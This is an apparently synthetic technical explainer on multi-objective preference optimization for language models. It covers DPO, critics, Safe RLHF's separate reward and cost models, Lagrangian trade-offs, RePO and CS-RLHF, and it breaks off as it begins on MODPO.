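# Critic-free multi-objective preference optimization and the provenance of objectives

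## Rewards, costs, critics and what provenance means here

Preference optimization is the stage of language-model training in which a model that already writes fluent text learns which of its possible answers people prefer. Developers usually want those answers to meet several goals at once. Most research focuses on two, helpfulness (the answer does what the user asked) and harmlessness (it does not endanger or wrong anybody). The two agree on most requests, but they can conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a more complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. A training method with two goals has to combine them somewhere because the model gives only one answer.

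There are two broad ways to combine the goals. The older one is reinforcement learning with critics, networks that predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and it can keep a separate critic for each goal. The newer one uses no critics and combines both goals in a loss computed on pairs of answers, usually a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). Provenance here is the record of which objective (helpfulness, safety or another) a label, a score, a value estimate or a learned tendency came from. The methods differ in which parts of this record they keep after combining the goals.

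Alignment researchers are interested in that record partly because costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, and outsiders know little about how the learned models of them work (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). Another argument is that values merged in training can outlive the reasons for them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

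The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x and two responses, one of which a human labeller (or another model) has marked as better. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other. To turn such marks into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge's preferring one response depends on the gap between the two scores:

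P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Because the probabilities depend only on gaps, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

A reward model is a network fitted to these comparisons. It takes a prompt and a whole response and outputs one number, the score. Training minimizes −log σ(gap) over the dataset, which widens the gap in favour of the response that people chose. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that computes the score at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

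Some information is lost before training starts. Labellers may grade responses on a scale of 1 to 5, but the grades are commonly reduced to "better" and "worse". Meta's Llama 2 kept the strength of the preference by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid, for instance 3 for a pair graded 5 and 2. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models grew. The reason for a preference can also be lost. Marking y_w as preferred doesn't record whether the labeller liked its accuracy or disliked the other answer's recipe for poison.

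### From the reward to the DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next stage trains the language model itself, called the policy and written π, to earn high scores. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so the objective charges the policy for drifting away from its starting point:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

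Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize for each prompt then equals KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference policy with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward.

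Z(x) runs over every possible text, which makes it far too expensive to compute. The way round it is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains no reward model and no Z, only the policy in training and the reference:

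L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

averaged over all the pairs. An ordinary classification loss has replaced the reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose only two responses exist, the reference gives each of them 50%, β is 1, and their rewards are 2 and 0. The formula for π_r then gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the logarithms of their ratios to the reference are 0.57 and −1.43. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by log Z = 1.43, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is still 2. If the rewards were 102 and 100, the policy and the log-ratios would be the same.

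The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. As the toy case shows, it gives the correct differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but the rewards for each prompt are shifted by an unknown constant. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form loses no generality. If the reference gives every response some probability, then among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, a policy can express exactly one in this way. During training, each pair pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, and pushes harder when the implicit reward ranks the two wrongly. On a summarization task with models of up to 6 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's outputs beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning.

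The derivation holds whatever r measures. If the labellers chose by helpfulness, the implicit reward approximates helpfulness. If they weighed helpfulness against harm in their heads, it approximates their combined judgment as a single number per response, and the loss contains no term from which anyone could recover the two separately.

### Why critic-free does not mean reward-model-free

A reward model scores a finished response. A critic, or value function, takes the prompt and the first t tokens of a response and predicts the score the response will get on average if the current policy writes the rest.

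V(x, y_1 … y_t) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y_1 … y_t ]

The reward model and the critic can have the same architecture, a language model with a layer that outputs a number, but developers train them differently. They train the reward model before reinforcement learning, on human comparisons, using only its output at the last token. They train the critic during reinforcement learning to predict, at every token, the scores that the policy's own responses receive, so its targets change as the policy changes.

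The difference between a reward model and a critic is large in practice. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gave standard reward models only the first half of each response and measured how often they ranked the better response higher. Across seven base models, accuracy was 48% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The same networks reached 84% to 94% on complete responses. Running an ordinary reward model on a prefix is therefore not enough to obtain a critic. Adding two terms to the training loss, which pull each intermediate output towards the later ones, raised the halfway accuracy to as much as 88.9%. A network trained this way could serve as both reward model and critic.

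The critic assigns credit. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, the score arrives only after the last token. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the policy writes a certain word, that word gets the credit for the rise. PPO computes an advantage for every token, which measures how much better things went than expected and scales the policy update. The critic adds to memory use, since PPO typically needs four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model (*Learning Without Critics?*, 2025).

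Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. All the tokens of a response share that advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a family with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as using a reward model to score each response. A critic-free method like GRPO may well use a reward model, then, while DPO in its basic form uses neither a critic nor a reward model.

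For provenance, this distinction means that a critic-free method can keep a reward model and a cost model entirely separate, but it loses the running, token-by-token estimate of how well each objective is being met.

That estimate may be worth less than the formula for V suggests. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, took responses to mathematics problems, stopped them at intermediate points and let the policy finish each one many times over, which gives a direct measurement of the true value at that point. The measured values often jumped sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. Part of the explanation is in the loss. When the only reward is a final result R, every token has R as its target, and the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

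average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the v_t within the response

The variance term penalizes any difference between one token's prediction and another's. Li and colleagues got a sharper critic by supervising only three well-separated positions per response, though ordinary critics still separated good responses from bad ones. These experiments had one objective and a right-or-wrong reward, so they are only indirect evidence about a critic for harm. They do suggest that a harm critic trained in the standard way would come closer to predicting the same value at every token than to showing where the harm arises.

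According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek got strong reasoning from its R1 model with GRPO, but interest has since revived. In more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally led when each update used few samples. GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew, though it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. Developers decide whether to use a critic based on accuracy and the compute required, so whether the per-token record survives is a side effect of that choice.

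### Adding a cost

Harmlessness enters as a second score, the cost c(x, y), which a cost model learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful. The simplest way to use it is scalarization, a weighted sum with fixed weights. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, objects that fixed weights presuppose one correct trade-off, when different deployments call for different ones. The alternative is to set a limit on cost and let the weight follow from it:

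maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined score as r − λ(c − d). Since λd is the same for every response, the policy maximizes r − λc. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when below. λ works like an exchange rate, so at λ = 3 a response needs three extra points of reward to make up for one point of cost.

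For any fixed λ, this is the problem solved above with r − λc in place of r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy times exp((r − λc)/β), again divided by a constant for each prompt, and the solution requires only one combined number per response. Choosing λ is a separate task. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) notes that an arbitrarily fixed λ need not lead to the solution of the constrained problem. The paper derives a closed-form function of λ whose optimum gives the right value, so a developer can set the weight first and then train the policy.

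The limit applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first applied it to every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all possible responses. A policy can meet the relaxed limit and still produce some very harmful responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions later fixes, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

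A limit also needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons cannot supply, because "A is more harmful than B" can be true of two dangerous answers or two innocuous ones. Dai and colleagues therefore also collected a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. Any cost score taken from a DPO-trained policy has the same problem. It contains an unknown constant for each prompt, so it can rank two responses to the same prompt by harm but cannot show whether either is under the limit.

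### Two pairs with the same sum

Suppose there are two preference pairs, each with responses A and B. In pair 1, A is 2 points more helpful than B and 1 point more harmful. For example, A might answer a question about household chemicals in full detail while B leaves some of it out. In pair 2, A and B are equally helpful and A is 1 point less harmful, for example because B adds an insult to the same information.

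| | A's lead in reward | A's lead in cost | Combined lead at λ = 1 | Combined lead at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +2 | +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 + 1 = +1 | 0 + 3 = +3 |

At λ = 1, the combined score favours A by 1 in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry judge using that score would choose A 73% of the time in either. If the policy then breaks its cost limit and λ rises to 3, the judge would choose A only 27% of the time in pair 1 but 95% of the time in pair 2.

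Someone who had stored only the two sums at λ = 1 could not have predicted this, or even told the pairs apart. A lead of +1 could come from a reward lead of 2 and a cost lead of 1, from leads of 0 and −1, or from any other combination in which the reward lead is one point larger than the cost lead. Knowing that λ was 1 still leaves one equation with two unknowns.

A second sum at a different known weight makes it possible to recover the separate leads. The drop in the combined lead divided by the rise in λ gives the cost lead, which is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1 for pair 1 and (1 − 3)/2 = −1 for pair 2. The reward leads of 2 and 0 follow. Separate values can therefore be recovered after two scores are combined, if enough other records exist. With real scores, the results would carry the errors of both sums, and those errors would grow as the two weights got closer together.

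### Where a record can sit

Surveys tend to treat this as a yes-or-no property. Paunova's comparison table has a column for whether a method gives interpretable scores for each objective, with a tick for Safe RLHF and a cross for DPO and the DPO variants it includes. One of those variants is MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO, and the same table lists its feedback as multi-objective pairs. Somebody therefore sorted the preferences by objective, which a single column cannot show alongside the lack of interpretable scores.

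Methods also combine objectives at different points. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reviews methods that avoid reinforcement learning, including some that optimize on reward and cost data separately, one that tries several fixed weights, and one that reorders the preference pairs so that a response that violates the safety guidelines always counts as the worse one. These methods leave different records of their objectives. A record of provenance can be kept in five places, and in each place a given method may keep the objectives separate, merge them in a way that can be reversed using another record, or merge them permanently.

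1. The label. With one label per objective, the dataset entry for pair 1 reads "A more helpful, A more harmful" and the entry for pair 2 reads "equally helpful, B more harmful". With one overall label, both may simply read "A better". The separate labels hold directions and no amounts, so even they do not contain the 2 and the 1.

2. The scoring model. A reward model and a cost model, kept apart, give back the two leads in pair 1 as +2 and +1, as far as they are accurate, and anybody who has them can recompute the sum at any λ. A single model fitted to overall preferences gives +1. Developers who discard their scoring models but keep the separate labels can train new ones.

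3. The per-token value estimate. Two critics follow expected reward and expected cost through a response as the policy writes it. One critic trained on r − λc follows only the blend, and a critic-free method has nothing to enter under this heading. The estimates also belong to the policy of the moment, so later on they are harder to rebuild than a scoring model.

4. The trade-off weight. It may be an explicit number, perhaps with a log of how it moved during training. It may also be implicit in a rule such as "unsafe always loses", or in the judgement of labellers who weighed the two goals without writing down how. Even an explicit weight does not separate a sum by itself, as the two pairs show, but without it a second sum is of little use.

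5. The trained policy. This is the record that every method leaves behind and often the only one that a developer publishes. After ideal training on r − λc at λ = 1, the policy's implicit reward gives A a lead of +1 in both pairs. It even contains some information about unfinished responses: in Nikulkov's tests, reward models trained with a DPO-style objective ranked the better response higher from its first half 74% to 80% of the time. Those partial scores, like the final ones, measure whatever mixture of objectives went into the labels.

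## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost critics

Safe RLHF separates helpfulness and harm in the labels, scoring models, critics and advantages, and combines them only when it updates the policy. Dai and colleagues presented it as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward while keeping a cost under a limit. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, is PPO with two advantages instead of one and a Lagrange multiplier that weights them. Several later methods change only one part of this design.

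### Two labels and two scoring models

Annotators label the answers in two stages. First they mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of fourteen categories of harm, which include hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. Then they compare two answers to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This produces two datasets over the same pairs. In the helpfulness data, y_w is the more helpful answer, but in the harm data it is the more harmful one, because a cost model has to give more harmful answers higher scores. Each answer in the harm data also has a sign s, which is +1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe.

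In early talks with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers could struggle to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so they wrote guides with examples. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed the entrance test. The labels therefore record helpfulness and harm as these guides define them.

The reward model R has the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The loss for the cost model C has two extra terms:

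L_cost = −log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · C(y_l) )

The first term ranks the two answers by harm. The other terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. For instance, an unsafe answer adds 1.31 to the loss if its cost is −1, but only 0.31 if its cost is +1. These terms are mathematically equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. They give cost a fixed zero, which is necessary for setting a limit on it.

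Both models are noisy. Over three rounds of training, the reward model agreed with the annotators' ranking on 76% to 78% of test pairs and the cost model on 74% to 76%. The cost model put 96% of answers on the correct side of zero in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the ranking term can outweigh the labels, because K answers to a prompt yield K(K−1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. In the paper's example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and a second, also safe, is slightly more harmful. With about five answers, the best-fitting cost for the second is +0.1, which marks it as unsafe. This calculation counts each answer's label once. The loss above includes both labels in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. The best-fitting cost C then satisfies σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45, so the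 second answer is still classified as safe.

In the paper's measurements, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The model gave a high cost to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of its wording. Even a cost score that is entirely separate from the reward can depend more on vocabulary than on harm.

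As a remedy, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains a cost model on 2,500 safe-or-unsafe labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried a similar approach, using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. The two classifiers learned from different data and were used in different training objectives, so the disagreement about rankings remains open.

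### From two critics to one gradient

Safe RLHF gives PPO two signals for every token and splits the KL penalty between them:

reward signal at token t = R(x, y) if t is the last token, otherwise 0, minus (β/2) · log(π/π_ref)

cost signal at token t = C(x, y) if t is the last token, otherwise 0, plus (β/2) · log(π/π_ref)

The log-ratio here is for a single token. At each point in an answer, one critic predicts the sum of the remaining reward signals and the other predicts the sum of the remaining cost signals. Generalized advantage estimation turns each critic's predictions into advantages. It first computes a one-step prediction error for each token, which is the signal at that token plus the critic's next prediction minus its current one. A token's advantage is the sum of the errors from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones.

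PPO then computes a loss from each advantage, clipped to limit how far one update can move the policy. The combined loss is

L = ( L_R − λ · L_C ) / (1 + λ)

*The Lagrange Algorithms*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, applies the same scaling directly to the advantages, giving (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ makes the absolute values of the two weights sum to 1. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 3 they get a quarter and three quarters. A rising λ therefore shifts the update towards safety without making it larger.

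The separate records of reward and cost end at this step. For example, one token might name an ingredient that makes a dangerous answer more complete, while another begins an irrelevant digression.

| | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined at λ = 1 | Combined at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | +1 | +2 | (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 | (1 − 6)/4 = −1.25 |
| Digression | −1 | 0 | (−1 − 0)/2 = −0.5 | (−1 − 0)/4 = −0.25 |

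At λ = 1, both tokens get an advantage of −0.5, one because it is harmful and the other because it is unhelpful. The critics still distinguish the two cases, but the policy update uses only the sum.

Dai and colleagues also trained the policy with an imitation loss on ordinary instruction-following examples, which uses no critic. The loss had a coefficient of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. In these rounds, the policy therefore learned partly from data other than the helpfulness and harm labels.

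Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty between the reward and cost signals so that the pull towards the reference policy stays constant as λ changes the trade-off between them. Subtracting λ times the cost signal from the reward signal gives R − λC − (β/2)(1 + λ) · log(π/π_ref), summed over the answer. Dividing by 1 + λ then leaves the KL term with a weight of β/2 for any λ.

The drawback is that neither critic estimates its objective alone. If the policy is likely to depart from the reference in the rest of the answer, the reward critic's forecast goes down and the cost critic's goes up, even when the text is harmless. With β at 0.1, as in all three rounds, and an expected log-ratio of 20 over the remaining tokens, the reward forecast would be one point too low and the cost forecast one point too high. Anyone who has both policies can correct this by estimating the remaining log-ratio through sampling,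 then adding the resulting KL term to the reward forecast and subtracting it from the cost forecast. Adding the two forecasts would also cancel the KL terms, but it would mix reward with cost.

### How the multiplier moves

Safe RLHF updates λ on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

The learning rate α was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the later ones, so the average answer then had to be three points inside the safe region. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same excess raises it only to 0.1008. This update keeps λ above zero, but λ recovers slowly once it is small.

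The more common rule, given in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, adds a multiple of the excess to λ and keeps λ from falling below zero. According to the same page, the results depend heavily on λ's starting value and learning rate. Setting either too high can reduce reward, and setting them too low can leave the policy in violation of the limit. A log of λ therefore records the trade-off actually applied during training, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

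The average cost in the update for λ is a moving average of the cost model's scores on finished answers. This update does not use the cost critic, which influences the policy only through the token-level advantages. A method without critics could keep the same cost model, limit and rule for λ.

### What survives the training run

Dai and colleagues released their data and training code, but they do not say how they initialized the two critics or whether they saved them at the end. One option is to start the critics from a reward model and a cost model, as Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) did when they later reran Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Each critic then starts out tied to one objective. Nikulkov's tests suggest that it may still be poor at evaluating unfinished answers,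 so it has to learn most of the per-token forecast during reinforcement learning.

A developer who has deleted the critics can recover much of what they predicted by having the policy finish a partial answer many times, as Li and colleagues did in mathematics, then scoring the results with R and C and averaging each set of scores. These averages contain no KL term, so they are cleaner records than the critics were. But they take a lot of compute, since twenty continuations at each of 300 tokens would require 6,000 completions for a single answer.

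The history of training is harder to reconstruct. To find out how much of a past update came from cost, a developer would need the policy and λ at that step, along with the reward and cost advantages or the means to recompute them. Safe RLHF also uses each round's result as the reference policy for the next round, and trains new reward and cost models in between. The difference between the final model and the original therefore accumulates over three rounds, each of which blends reward and cost with its own scores and its own λ.

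### What the three rounds achieved

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third-round model's answers. In Elo ratings, which are computed from head-to-head comparisons, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness.

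These gains come from the whole pipeline, including the new prompts and fresh labels in each round. Dai and colleagues ran two more comparisons that come closer to isolating the effect of separating reward from cost.

Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately evidently made the task clearer. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. Ignoring ties, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. Researchers who checked samples also approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. A policy trained with ordinary PPO on the combined labels became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. That policy also had no cost model or limit on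 cost, so the result does not isolate the effect of the labels.

The second comparison was with reward shaping, which trains on the single score R − νC with a fixed weight ν. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still performed worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation.

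This comparison does not establish that two critics are better than one, because λ changed only in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues designed it to test a changing balance against a fixed one, and they do not say how many critics the reward-shaping runs used. The KL penalty may have differed too. At ν = 100 it would be negligible beside the scores, unless the baseline rescaled them as Safe RLHF does. An experiment to isolate the effect of the critics would use the same sequence of λ values in two runs, one with separate critics and one with a single critic trained on R − λC. None of the reported comparisons does this.

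### Whether separate critics train a better policy

In theory, perfect separate critics for reward and cost would give the policy the same update as a perfect single critic for R − λC. Expected values add, so the single critic's output would equal the reward critic's forecast minus λ times the cost critic's. Any benefit from separate critics has to come from the errors of real critics or from an update rule that does more than take this weighted difference. Errors are a plausible source in Safe RLHF because a single critic's target would change whenever λ changed, while the separate critics' targets do not depend on λ directly.

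The clearest test so far comes from image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. The critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished, noisy image, much as a language-model critic does from an unfinished answer. To train on three rewards at once, they gave one shared network a small output layer, or head, for each reward. They compared this with a single head that predicted all the rewards together.

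| Reward | Separate heads | Shared head |
|---|---|---|
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP) | 0.2896 | 0.2804 |
| Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | 0.3441 | 0.3138 |
| Correct objects and arrangement (GenEval) | 0.4986 | 0.4238 |

Separate heads did better on all three, by about 3%, 10% and 18%. The main experiments weighted the rewards equally throughout, so the comparison is not confounded by a changing λ, as it is in Safe RLHF. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to the different scales of the rewards and to less interference between them. Reward and cost can also differ in scale in language models, so a similar effect is plausible there. But the experiment used no text or harm score, and the table gives one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

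Liang and colleagues also found the critic useful after training, when they used its gradient to steer the finished model as it generated new images. On the older of their two image models, steering alone beat generating several images and keeping the one with the highest reward. They tested steering with only one reward at a time, but a critic with one head per objective could in principle let a user choose which objective to steer by.

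For language models, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use separate heads in an update rule that does more than add. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, has a critic with K heads for K objectives and computes K advantages for every token. The KL penalty goes into every objective here too. The method then looks for tokens that are bad for one objective and good for the others taken together. If objective k has a negative advantage and the others have a weighted, normalized sum S that is not negative, a mask shrinks the negative advantage by the factor

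m = 2σ(−S/τ)

The factor is 1 when S is 0 and approaches 0 as S grows, and a smaller τ makes the change sharper. Finally, the method multiplies each advantage by its mask and weight and sums the results, so the policy again receives one number per token.

Suppose two objectives each have a weight of one half, and a token has advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. A plain sum gives 0, so the token produces no update. With τ = 1, the mask on the harmlessness term is 0.54 and the sum becomes 0.5 − 0.27 = +0.23. With τ = 0.05, which did best in the tests, the mask is nearly 0 and the sum is about +0.5. A token with advantages of 0 and 0 has a sum of 0 in every case. A single critic trained on the weighted sum could not distinguish these two tokens, so keeping the advantages separate changes what the policy learns here.

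The direction of the change is a concern for safety because, with two objectives, the mask depends on the size of the gain and ignores the size of the loss. If the harmlessness advantage were −3, the plain sum would be −1, but at τ = 0.05 the masked sum would still be +0.5. A Lagrangian method would penalize that token more as λ rose. Tan and colleagues defend the leniency as a temporary sacrifice that lets training escape poor compromises. They prove that the effect fades as training converges, under assumptions that include shrinking advantages.

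Their results do not show a loss of harmlessness. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the method averaged 7.49 over helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by another language model. The best competing multi-objective method reached 7.03, and the better of two single-objective runs reached 7.13. Scores varied widely between test prompts, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Removing the mask lowered the rewards, but that version still had separate heads. The experiment therefore supports one way of using separate advantages but leaves open whether separate heads help when the update simply adds the advantages together.

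### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues accept the two critics but object to the limit on cost. The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones, an effect they call safety compensation. For example, if a policy answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at +5, the average is −2.5. The policy meets a limit of 0 and λ falls, even though the second answer is unsafe.

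The experiment used prompts chosen to produce the effect. Alpaca-7B's average cost on them was already below zero, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe, so Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to improve. In five runs with different random seeds, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) addresses this by replacing the cost C with max(C, 0). The two answers above then count as 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a zero average requires every answer to be safe. PPO can handle this constraint because it is still on an average. RePO raises its penalty weight λ by a multiple of this average, up to a fixed maximum, and never lowers it.

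The same method does not work with advantages, because a negative cost advantage only means that a token made the answer safer than expected. RePO instead uses the cost model to classify each finished answer in a batch as safe or unsafe. Safe answers contribute only the reward loss L_R, while unsafe ones contribute (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF. This also makes provenance clearer, because the reward critic alone determines the update from a safe answer. That critic still reflects more than reward, since RePO includes the whole KL penalty in both critics' targets. With β at 0.05, this is the same amount as half the penalty at Safe RLHF's β of 0.1.

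| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

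The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF illustrates the objection. Its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit, but the cost model rejects nearly a quarter of its answers. RePO also kept helpfulness slightly above the starting level on both models, while Safe RLHF reduced it.

The size of RePO's lead is less certain than its direction. On Alpaca, RePO is compared with the published Safe RLHF model from the first of the three rounds, before any red-teaming. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, but with different learning rates and an extra scaling of the reward loss in RePO. The cost model used in the table also guided the training. GPT-4, partly using other prompts, judged every model much more harshly, but its verdicts put the methods in the same order.

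*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also abandons the moving multiplier, but it keeps the average. Its method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

average reward − λ · max( average cost − limit, 0 )

with a fixed λ. The order of operations matters. RePO cuts off each answer's cost at zero and then averages, whereas CS-RLHF averages first, so the policy with costs of −10 and +5 would incur no penalty. The paper defends this choice on the ground that a limit on every single answer would make the optimization brittle. In return it offers a guarantee for the average: if no reward exceeds R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost of the best policy within ε of the limit. With rewards of up to 10, a weight of 20 would allow an excess of at most 0.5. The proof takes the reward of the best permitted policy to be non-negative, and it concerns the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

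A fixed weight λ makes the trade-off simpler to record. At each step, cost either has weight λ in the update or has no influence, so a log needs only the value of λ and an on-off entry for each step. Fixing the weight also makes the choice of λ more important. In a test with λ fixed at 30, every answer stayed in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe. The fixed λ was also larger, so these results do not show whether the difference came from the size of λ or from fixing it.

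In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. CS-RLHF replaces both the cost model and the penalty, and the paper leaves separating their effects to future work.

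## MODPO: a second objective as a margin in the loss

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) uses no critics. The policy learns from preference labels for one objective, while scores for the other objectives enter the DPO loss as a margin. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, developed it for cases where users disagree about priorities and a developer wants several models, each trained with different weights on the same objectives. Developers usually produced such models with multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which runs reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of reward-model scores. MODPO has the same ideal solution but needs only a classification loss on existing pairs.

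### From a weighted sum to a loss

Let r_1 … r_n be the scores for n objectives. Higher is always better, so the safety score is minus the cost. Let w_1 … w_n be their weights, which add up to 1 (the w in y_w is unrelated and still marks the preferred response). The goal is the policy that solves

maximize E[ w_1·r_1 + … + w_n·r_n ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

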